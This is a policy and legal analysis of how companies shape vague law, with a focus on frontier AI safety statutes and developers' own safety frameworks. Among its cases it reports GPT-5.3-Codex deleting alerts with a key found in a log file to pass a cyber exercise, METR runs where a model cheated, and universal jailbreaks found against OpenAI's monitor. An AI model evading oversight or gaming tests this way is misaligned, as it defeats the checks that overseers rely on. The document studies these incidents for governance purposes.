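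A judge could not have predicted these results by reading the policies. On paper, a grievance procedure with written steps and a right to be heard looks more substantial than a training session for managers, which might consist of a few slides. Researchers learned how their effects differ by comparing hundreds of companies over decades, and no single lawsuit provides that evidence.

Contributors to a 2019 symposium on *Working Law* in *Law & Social Inquiry* were largely sympathetic, and their criticisms mostly concern the limits of the theory. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts that managerialization can weaken civil rights law but argues that whether it harms equality depends on the surrounding economic and legal system. In the United States, market capitalism and a liberal conception of law usually make managerialization harmful, and they also block reforms that would stop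 judges from deferring to it. If that is right, the employment findings cannot be assumed to hold in a country or industry where workers, consumers or officials have more power.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* asks how power affects which symbols of compliance become established. In the research on diversity programs, for example, training is among the more common measures even though goals and timetables work better. One plausible reason is that training, unlike goals, does not restrict whom managers can promote. Edelman's account of companies copying one another explains why a structure spreads once it is popular, but it explains less about why employers first preferred the weaker structures. The essay also asks whether legal reforms can limit endogeneity, which research on consumer law helps to answer.

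### Lemon laws in California and Vermont

Another contributor to the symposium, Kimberly Krawiec, thought the theory fitted financial regulation well. The publisher's page for Edelman's book quotes her as saying that the two fields share ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of outcomes, and intermediaries, such as lawyers, who interpret the law for companies. Shauhin Talesh, a sociologist and law professor, looked for the same process in consumer law.

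Talesh's *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (2009) examines court decisions and more than 35 years of legislative history on California's lemon laws. These laws entitle the buyer of a seriously defective new car to a refund or a replacement if the manufacturer cannot repair it after a reasonable number of attempts. Car manufacturers responded to the state's strong warranty laws by creating their own programs for resolving disputes. The legislature and the courts then incorporated these programs into the law, so that many of a buyer's rights came to depend on using them first. For instance, the California statute generally requires a buyer to try a manufacturer's state-certified program before relying on a legal presumption that the car is a lemon.

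The sequence resembles the history of the grievance procedure, but legislators played a larger part. Talesh combined Edelman's theory with research on how businesses influence politics, because manufacturers were shaping the law in both ways. They had already built the programs when they sought favorable legislation, so they could offer lawmakers a working system instead of a proposal. This makes it difficult to say how much of the outcome was legal endogeneity and how much was ordinary lobbying.

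*How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (Talesh, 2012) compares arbitration under the similar lemon laws of California and Vermont. In California, manufacturers fund the programs and outside organizations operate them. In Vermont, a state board made up of a car dealer, an automobile technician and three people with no involvement in the industry hears the disputes. Talesh interviewed people in both systems and attended the arbitrators' training.

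He found that business values influenced arbitrators' understanding of the law more in California than in Vermont, where the process included consumers' perspectives as well as those of business. The two states' similar statutes had come to mean different things in practice, and manufacturers, which are repeatedly involved in these disputes, had a greater advantage under California's system.

Talesh cautioned that his data could not prove that the design of the system caused the difference. California has roughly sixty times as many people as Vermont, and a small state board may have more time for each buyer. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that endogeneity is not inevitable. It also suggests that a procedure run by an outside organization may not be independent if the regulated companies pay for it and the arbitrators' training reflects the companies' view of the problem.

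### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Research on privacy law gives a more favorable account of how companies handle vague duties. The United States has no general federal privacy statute for businesses, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied heavily on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. The officers said privacy meant respecting customers' expectations about how a company would handle their information, which went further than following specific rules.

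The law's ambiguity helped privacy officers. They could not give executives a checklist that was certain to satisfy the FTC, because nobody knew what it would object to next, so they had a reason to be involved in decisions about new products. State laws that required companies to disclose data breaches added to the pressure by making failures public. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the comparison to four European countries. They found the strongest corporate privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more open-ended, while companies in France and Spain tended to focus on formal compliance steps.

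Edelman counts ambiguity among the causes of legal endogeneity, but Bamberger and Mulligan's research on privacy suggests that it can also make companies do more, as long as an active regulator might still find their efforts insufficient. In the early years of Title VII, by contrast, the EEOC could not sue employers. Enforcement may therefore explain the difference between the employment and privacy findings better than the wording of the two laws does.

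Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed people lower down in companies and reached a less encouraging conclusion. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he found that engineers and others who built technology products generally had a narrow idea of privacy, which had little effect on their designs. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory directly, arguing that companies pass their privacy duties to compliance staff, outside lawyers and software vendors, whose records are beginning to stand in for actual protection.

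*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reviews this research. According to the paper, Waldman blames weak privacy protection on extensive documentation and an emphasis on procedures over specific results. In his view, privacy professionals work under such tight constraints that their efforts end up serving the companies' interest in collecting data.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to successful privacy officers, who had reason to describe their work favorably and may have had unusual influence. Waldman's engineers might not have known what senior staff decided before a project reached them. A company could have a sincere and powerful privacy officer and still release a product whose designers barely thought about privacy.

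Neither body of work tests the last stage of the theory as thoroughly as the employment research does, because the FTC usually settles and few privacy disputes reach a full decision in court. The FTC's 2011 settlement with Google was the first to require a comprehensive privacy program, and its 2012 order required one from Facebook. In both, the FTC prescribed the kind of internal structure that privacy professionals had been building. But it did not treat that structure as conclusive proof of compliance. In 2019, it accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

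### Ethics teams at technology companies

Ahlawat and colleagues looked for a similar gap between structures and products in AI ethics work. They interviewed 26 people in the United States, including software engineers, product managers and researchers, who did this work at technology companies or had done it within the previous three years.

The interviewees had little formal power over products. They often relied on personal relationships to get product teams to listen, and they had no settled procedure for working with those teams. They found it difficult to turn academic research on AI ethics into something an engineer could use, and hard to explain to colleagues harms that had not yet happened. Proposed changes sometimes conflicted with launch dates or planned features. Much depended on whether senior leaders supported the work.

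The interviewees tried to make their influence last by turning individual efforts into routine. They added steps to the product release process, standardized documentation and built tools that other teams could reuse. Companies adopted many of these practices, but persuading product teams to change their plans was harder. Interviewees made more progress when they could say that a regulator might require the change or that it would improve the product's quality.

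Ahlawat and colleagues infer from these accounts that companies practice a "minimum viable ethics". The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can launch. Ethics work continues when it fits a company's existing concerns about compliance or quality, and ethical issues that fit neither tend to be dropped. The researchers also infer significant decoupling, meaning that a company can have well-established ethics practices that do not change what it builds.

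The evidence for decoupling comes from people who had tried to change products, and they may remember the arguments they lost better than the problems they prevented. Product managers who worked with them might give a different account. The researchers set out to study people's own experiences, so they did not trace individual decisions through company records. The study also does not examine how judges or regulators view ethics teams, so it bears only on the earlier stages of Edelman's theory, which take place inside companies.

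It is also uncertain how well the findings describe the teams that assess severe risks at frontier developers. The interviewees worked on general AI ethics at various technology companies. A safety team may have more authority if its company has publicly promised not to release a model until it passes evaluations. It could also face stronger pressure, since delaying a major model costs far more than changing a feature.

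Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that future regulation might help ethics professionals influence products. The spread of grievance procedures under civil rights law is a reason for caution. A new law might help an AI ethics team secure a mandatory review before every launch, but not the power to stop a launch.

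## What frontier AI statutes leave developers to define

The frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois require a risk assessment for every major release, but none expressly lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills that would have let a court decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Under the current statutes, the developer chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalize it for failing to follow its written commitments.

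### SB 1047 and reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so no court applied it.

The bill would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Both duties would have applied regardless of what the developer had promised. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, an early version of what SB 53 calls a framework, with protections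 that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked. A developer with a weak protocol would therefore have broken the law even if it followed the protocol exactly.

The bill did not define reasonable care, but it listed four things for a court to consider:

1. The quality of the developer's protocol.
2. How faithfully the developer followed it.
3. Whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was better or worse than the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.
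4. How well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk.

SB 1047 would therefore have written industry custom into the test. But the bill called all four considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer whose protocol matched its competitors' could still have lost. A judge who deferred to a protocol in Edelman's sense would have ignored the bill's instruction to consider its quality. The bill also required a senior officer to assess each year the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. Few companies would volunteer such an assessment, which would have been useful to a plaintiff.

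The list still gave developers considerable influence. A judge needs something to compare a protocol with to assess its quality, and the other developers' protocols would have been public. All four considerations concern what the developer wrote or how it managed risk, and none directly concerns whether an affordable precaution would have prevented the harm, although a court could also have considered that.

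An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have created a state Frontier Model Division to issue guidance, standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from hazardous models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The final bill omitted the division and instead required developers to "consider" industry best practices along with guidance from federal and state agencies and other reputable standard-setters.

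### SB 53 and the developer's own framework

California tried again a year later with a very different approach in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations (SB 53's word for safeguards), outside assessments, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company.

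The legislature did define the harm that the framework has to address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

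SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how capable a model must be to reach a threshold. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps a trained virologist make a new one. The second company could release a model that the first would have to hold back, and both could be complying with the law.

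SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations in response to its assessments, but it requires no particular mitigation and sets no minimum level of protection. The word "adequacy" appears in a clause about reviewing assessments and mitigations before a model is deployed, but the developer conducts that review itself.

**Standards and best practices.** SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to cover how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause names no standard and does not specify how much of one a developer has to adopt. A developer could plausibly comply by explaining why it follows one standard and not another. Developers can also help create the industry consensus that each of them then describes. For the report that accompanies a new model, SB 53 encourages but does not require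 developers to match or exceed industry best practices.

No state agency fills these gaps. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, but SB 53 does not authorize it to approve a framework or set minimum requirements for one. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend updates to certain definitions, but those definitions determine which models and companies the act covers, not how safe a model must be.

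SB 53 refers to reasonableness in its ban on misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. The ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances".

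Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, and outsiders then get past them easily. If the developer knew its tests had failed, it would have no defense. If it believed the claim, a court would still have to decide whether the belief was reasonable, because the exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. The judge would probably ask how thoroughly the developer had tested the safeguards and how other developers support similar claims. Industry custom could therefore influence how courts apply this part of SB 53, even though the act does not mention custom there.

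Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act classifies as large. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a court may have to decide whether a developer that skips a promised test on three models has committed one violation or three. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

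SB 53 was stricter before its final amendments. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, among other changes. Anthropic, one of the developers the law would regulate, supported the bill.

The idea of a general duty remains in SB 53's findings, the introductory statements that explain the law's purpose. The legislature says there that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But findings do not impose duties, and SB 53 contains no penalty for failing to take due care.

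### What New York repealed

New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. It required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. It defined a safety protocol as a document describing "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce" the danger. Under that definition, a company could not satisfy the law by writing down whatever it already did. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

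Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Legislators introduced the amendments in January, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act "closely tracks" California's in many respects.

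The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repealed the earlier text in full and dropped both the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk. From January 2027, a large developer must instead publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics as in California. Penalties are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act no longer expressly provides for an injunction, although the attorney general may be able to seek one under other state law.

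The amended act still differs from SB 53 in two ways that could matter in court. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A vague framework is therefore easier to challenge in New York. New York also authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write regulations implementing the act. The act specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements but not minimum safeguards, so a developer could argue that the office has no power to impose such safeguards.

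In California the governor rejected the general duty, and in New York the governor and legislature removed it before a court could interpret it. Legislators changed the words openly, which differs from legal endogeneity in Edelman's usual sense. It more closely resembles Talesh's account of lemon laws, in which California's legislature built manufacturers' existing programs into the statute. Lawmakers in both states also acknowledged where the idea of a framework came from, noting in their findings that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were disclosing enough.

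### Illinois and the missing federal law

Illinois followed the same model with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, including the weaker verb "approaches". From January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York and that only the attorney general can enforce the act.

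The table compares the main duties in these texts.

| Duty | Open terms | Who defines them first | Who enforces the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent critical harm (SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act only) | "Appropriate safeguards", "unreasonable risk" | A court, with the developer's protocol as evidence | Attorney general |
| Publish a framework (all three statutes) | How much description is enough | The developer | Attorney general |
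| Follow the framework (all three statutes) | Thresholds, mitigations and their adequacy | The developer | Attorney general |
| Describe the use of standards (all three statutes) | "Industry-consensus best practices" | Developers and standards bodies | Attorney general, through the framework |
| Avoid misleading statements (all three statutes) | "Reasonable under the circumstances" | A court | Attorney general |

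Developers are likely to write one framework for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states and nationwide. If so, New York's requirement of detail may also give Californians a more detailed framework to read.

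A federal law could change this, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but the order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. At the Illinois signing in July 2026, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

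Federal officials could also supply some of the missing definitions without preempting the states. California and New York let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule or guidance document. In Illinois, a developer that follows a federal document designated by the state can count as complying with the whole act, provided the document addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and requires independent audits. If a federal agency published such guidance, Illinois could judge developers by a text that neither they nor the state legislature wrote.

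### Endogeneity by statutory design

The grievance procedure gained its legal weight as judges came to accept it over several decades. It mainly helped employers defend themselves, and an employer did not violate Title VII just by ignoring its own procedure.

The frontier AI statutes produce endogeneity by design, because they require developers to comply with frameworks they write themselves. Once that duty takes effect, the attorney general can use a framework against the developer that wrote it, and no court has to accept the framework first. A developer that publishes a framework and ignores it is breaking the law, whereas an unused policy might have helped an employer in a discrimination case. Edelman's main worry was that courts would accept structures that existed only on paper, and the duty to "implement" and "comply with" a framework addresses that worry.

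The design is much weaker when a developer promises little in its framework. Suppose two developers, Northgate and Lowfield, have models that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Northgate promises in its framework to hold back such a model until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Under pressure from a competitor, it releases the model a week before the testers finish. Lowfield promises in its framework to review its test results and apply whatever mitigations it considers appropriate. It reviews the results, decides that a warning in its terms of use is enough, and releases the model.

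Northgate has violated its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Lowfield has arguably done everything it promised, although its release is more dangerous. SB 1047 would have let a court penalize Lowfield for failing to take reasonable care if the model then caused serious harm. The first RAISE Act would have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable.

The attorney general would still have arguments against Lowfield. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and it defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document that leaves every decision for later might not count as a set of protocols. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. In New York, the attorney general could argue that Lowfield had not described its approach in detail.

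A judge would then have to decide how much detail is enough, and the statutes provide no measure. The judge would naturally compare Lowfield's framework with those of other developers. It would look deficient if most of them gave numerical thresholds and named specific tests, but normal if most were just as vague. Judicial drift could therefore return through a duty that the legislature thought it was leaving each company to define.

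The wording of a framework can also be unclear, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. When a developer promises "sufficient" safeguards, a judge could decide independently what that word requires, or accept the developer's conclusion that its safeguards were sufficient. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and applying that rule to a framework would favor the state. But a framework is not a contract, and courts sometimes narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, which would favor the developer. The statutes do not specify which approach applies.

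The three enacted statutes also leave open how a framework should affect a negligence suit. SB 1047 gave courts a list of considerations for its own duty of reasonable care, but the enacted statutes do not make compliance with a framework a safe harbor or evidence of reasonable care. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly preserve duties under other laws, so the attorney general or an injured person could still sue a developer that followed its framework. California's suit against OpenAI includes a public nuisance claim, a much older kind of action. But the California and New York legislatures called frameworks an "industry best practice". In a negligence suit, a plaintiff could quote that phrase against a company without a proper framework, and a company with one could quote it as evidence of care.

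With penalties this low, a company might accept paying $1 million to release an important model a month earlier. But it also risks relatively little by making a detailed promise, so it has less reason to weaken its framework than if each broken promise could cost $30 million. Higher penalties would do more for safety if the law also set minimum requirements that companies could not override in their own frameworks.

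### The case for letting developers write first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this design as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 relies on developers to design suitable practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise. It also requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, so that government bodies can check their claims and use what they learn to write better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI policy.

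The argument for letting developers define terms is strongest for thresholds. A legislature that specified a biology test in 2023 might have chosen one that later models could pass easily without being able to help anyone make a weapon. Different companies can try different tests, and publication lets outsiders compare them. A written framework also helps employees who notice a problem. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing severe risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act. Those employees can be more confident that the company skipped a test in its framework than that it failed to take reasonable care.

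It is less certain how much evidence SB 53 will produce. Large developers must publish assessment summaries at each release and send California a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but the law gives officials no routine right to see it. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted protocol on request. Under SB 53, the attorney general would probably have to rely on general powers to investigate, which are easier to use once someone suspects a violation.

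The incident reports may also miss important warnings. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, unless another part of the definition applies. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer might therefore not have to report a theft that nobody had yet exploited, even though it would be useful evidence for a future rule. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

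The evidence may also reflect the developers' view of the problem. If companies report mainly on the dangers they have thresholds for, officials will learn less about the others. People who change employers can spread the same assumptions, much as personnel professionals spread the grievance procedure. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves do not show that the report's advice is biased. Few people understand both the technology and the law, and companies and regulators both want to hire them.

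New York may be the first state to test whether this evidence leads to firmer rules. In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced a bill that would require regulations by July 2028 setting minimum standards for frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", which would restore some of the language the legislature had repealed two months earlier. The state office would have to consider industry best practices and seek comments from developers, academics, civil society and the attorney general. Developers' practices would still influence the standards, but Lowfield could no longer comply by promising only what it considered appropriate.

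## Thresholds, safeguards and evaluations as measures of compliance

To penalize a developer for breaking its safety framework, a state has to show what the framework required. It might argue that a model had reached a capability threshold, that the safeguards were too weak, or that the evaluations did not test what the developer had promised to test. Developers define these terms themselves, and the same model can pass or fail depending on details that a framework may leave out.

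### Capability thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both set two levels of danger for biological and chemical weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a "regulated or novel biological threat" from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* labels help with known weapons CB-1 and help with novel ones CB-2.

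OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels seem to classify some abilities differently. If a model could run a robotic laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen by itself, that ability would be Critical under OpenAI's wording, but would seem to belong to the lower level under Anthropic's division between known and novel weapons. The difference matters because OpenAI promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, while at High it can continue development and release the model once its protections are sufficient.

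A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, which stops the threshold from rising as ordinary software improves. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

Developers also choose how severe a harm their thresholds address. OpenAI designed its thresholds around severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the statute without reaching the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds were designed to catch.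 OpenAI says that its other safety measures address many smaller harms.

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but someone still has to decide which models it covers. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on research by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that takes actions on a user's behalf.

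Courts could find these thresholds useful even when no developer has broken a promise. A judge deciding whether a company should have held a model back needs some point at which the danger becomes unacceptable, and "helps a novice make a known weapon" is easy to understand. But if courts made that the general test, they would be adopting one company's decision about which threats to prioritize, and a developer whose model helped only trained virologists could argue that it owed no special precautions.

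### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets out a procedure for deciding what is sufficient rather than specifying how much risk may remain. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, and what risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the final decision, but OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so in practice safeguards are sufficient when the company's leaders are satisfied with them.

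Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. Taken literally, the title may be too strong, since OpenAI does require safeguards at its High capability threshold. But OpenAI chooses which safeguards to use and decides how effective each one must be. It also warns readers not to treat its list of possible safeguards as a "definitive checklist".

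The February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, shows what can count as sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of an automated monitor meant to block dangerous requests and answers. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to produce prohibited material. They submitted 21 attempts, of which six worked completely and 14 partly. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

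OpenAI still found the risk sufficiently minimized. It reasoned that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that it could detect and ban people who used them, and that it would fix the ones that became public. The monitor was only one layer of protection, and the two testing exercises used earlier Codex models. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but another expert could have looked at the same results and asked for a better monitor first.

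In a lawsuit, a judge could examine these results or just note that a specialist group had reviewed a detailed report and approved the release. The second approach would be deference in Edelman's sense. It would be tempting because the review, like a grievance procedure, resembles a hearing. But unlike a court, the group advises a company that wants to sell the model.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor did and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these limits, industry custom can still weaken a company's own commitments before any court has considered what custom requires.

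### Evaluations and scoring rules

In June 2026, METR published time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

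Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on the lowest estimate and well above it on the other two. The developer could argue that cheating should count as failure because the model did not do the task. A regulator could answer that a model capable of passing a test by cheating is the kind that needs stronger safeguards. Both arguments are sensible, so a developer that has not chosen its scoring rule in advance can pick one after seeing the results.

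OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-5.3-Codex. In one exercise, the model had to break into a simulated network without triggering too many alerts. It triggered too many, but then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and reached its target. After OpenAI fixed the oversight that had exposed the key, the model failed the exercise. OpenAI recorded the exercise as a failure and published an overall pass rate of 80%, or 12 of 15 exercises. Counting the first attempt would have made it 13 of 15. OpenAI disclosed what happened, and the choice made no difference in this case because the model met the company's cybersecurity thresholds either way.

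Some of OpenAI's scoring rules are cautious. When it decides whether a model has reached a biological threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so that a model does not appear less capable because it declined to help. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on mixed evidence: the model passed all three of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular. A developer wanting to avoid stronger safeguards could have relied on the CyScenarioBench result.

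Evaluations can also miss a problem altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. A court that treated passing the original tests as proof of reasonable care would have approved a model that its own developer later considered unready.

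A developer that promises to evaluate its models also has to specify when a new evaluation is necessary. Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Gallagher reports that in February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had also conducted additional ones. An increase that large is hard to call immaterial, although a better score on reasoning puzzles does not necessarily mean that a model is more dangerous.

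A judge can easily check whether a developer ran an evaluation, but it usually takes an expert to tell whether the evaluation measured the right thing. If courts check only whether evaluations were run, "adequate testing" could come to mean running the same tests as other developers, with whatever scoring rules those developers use. It would be more useful for courts to ask whether the developer had written down, before testing, which result would make it delay the release.

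### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 also led to the first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53, which had taken effect the previous month. The dispute is about a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. One column requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it. The requirement does not mention the model's autonomy.

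According to the next column to the left, which describes the risks, a model that can get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability and activating the associated safeguards. But it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range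 autonomy, and that it had no evidence the model had the necessary autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by failing to follow its own framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied. The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability and should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

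The framework's wording better supports the Midas Project's reading. The column of requirements contains no condition about autonomy, and at least one outside reader had interpreted it as the Midas Project does long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, though it added "probably". Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued that the model had low autonomy in a Safeguards Report, rather than treating low autonomy as a reason not to need one.

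OpenAI's reading also has some support. The table links autonomy to the risk that misalignment safeguards most clearly address. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report when a model is at High in any category. That entry would be redundant for cybersecurity if High capability alone triggered the requirement.

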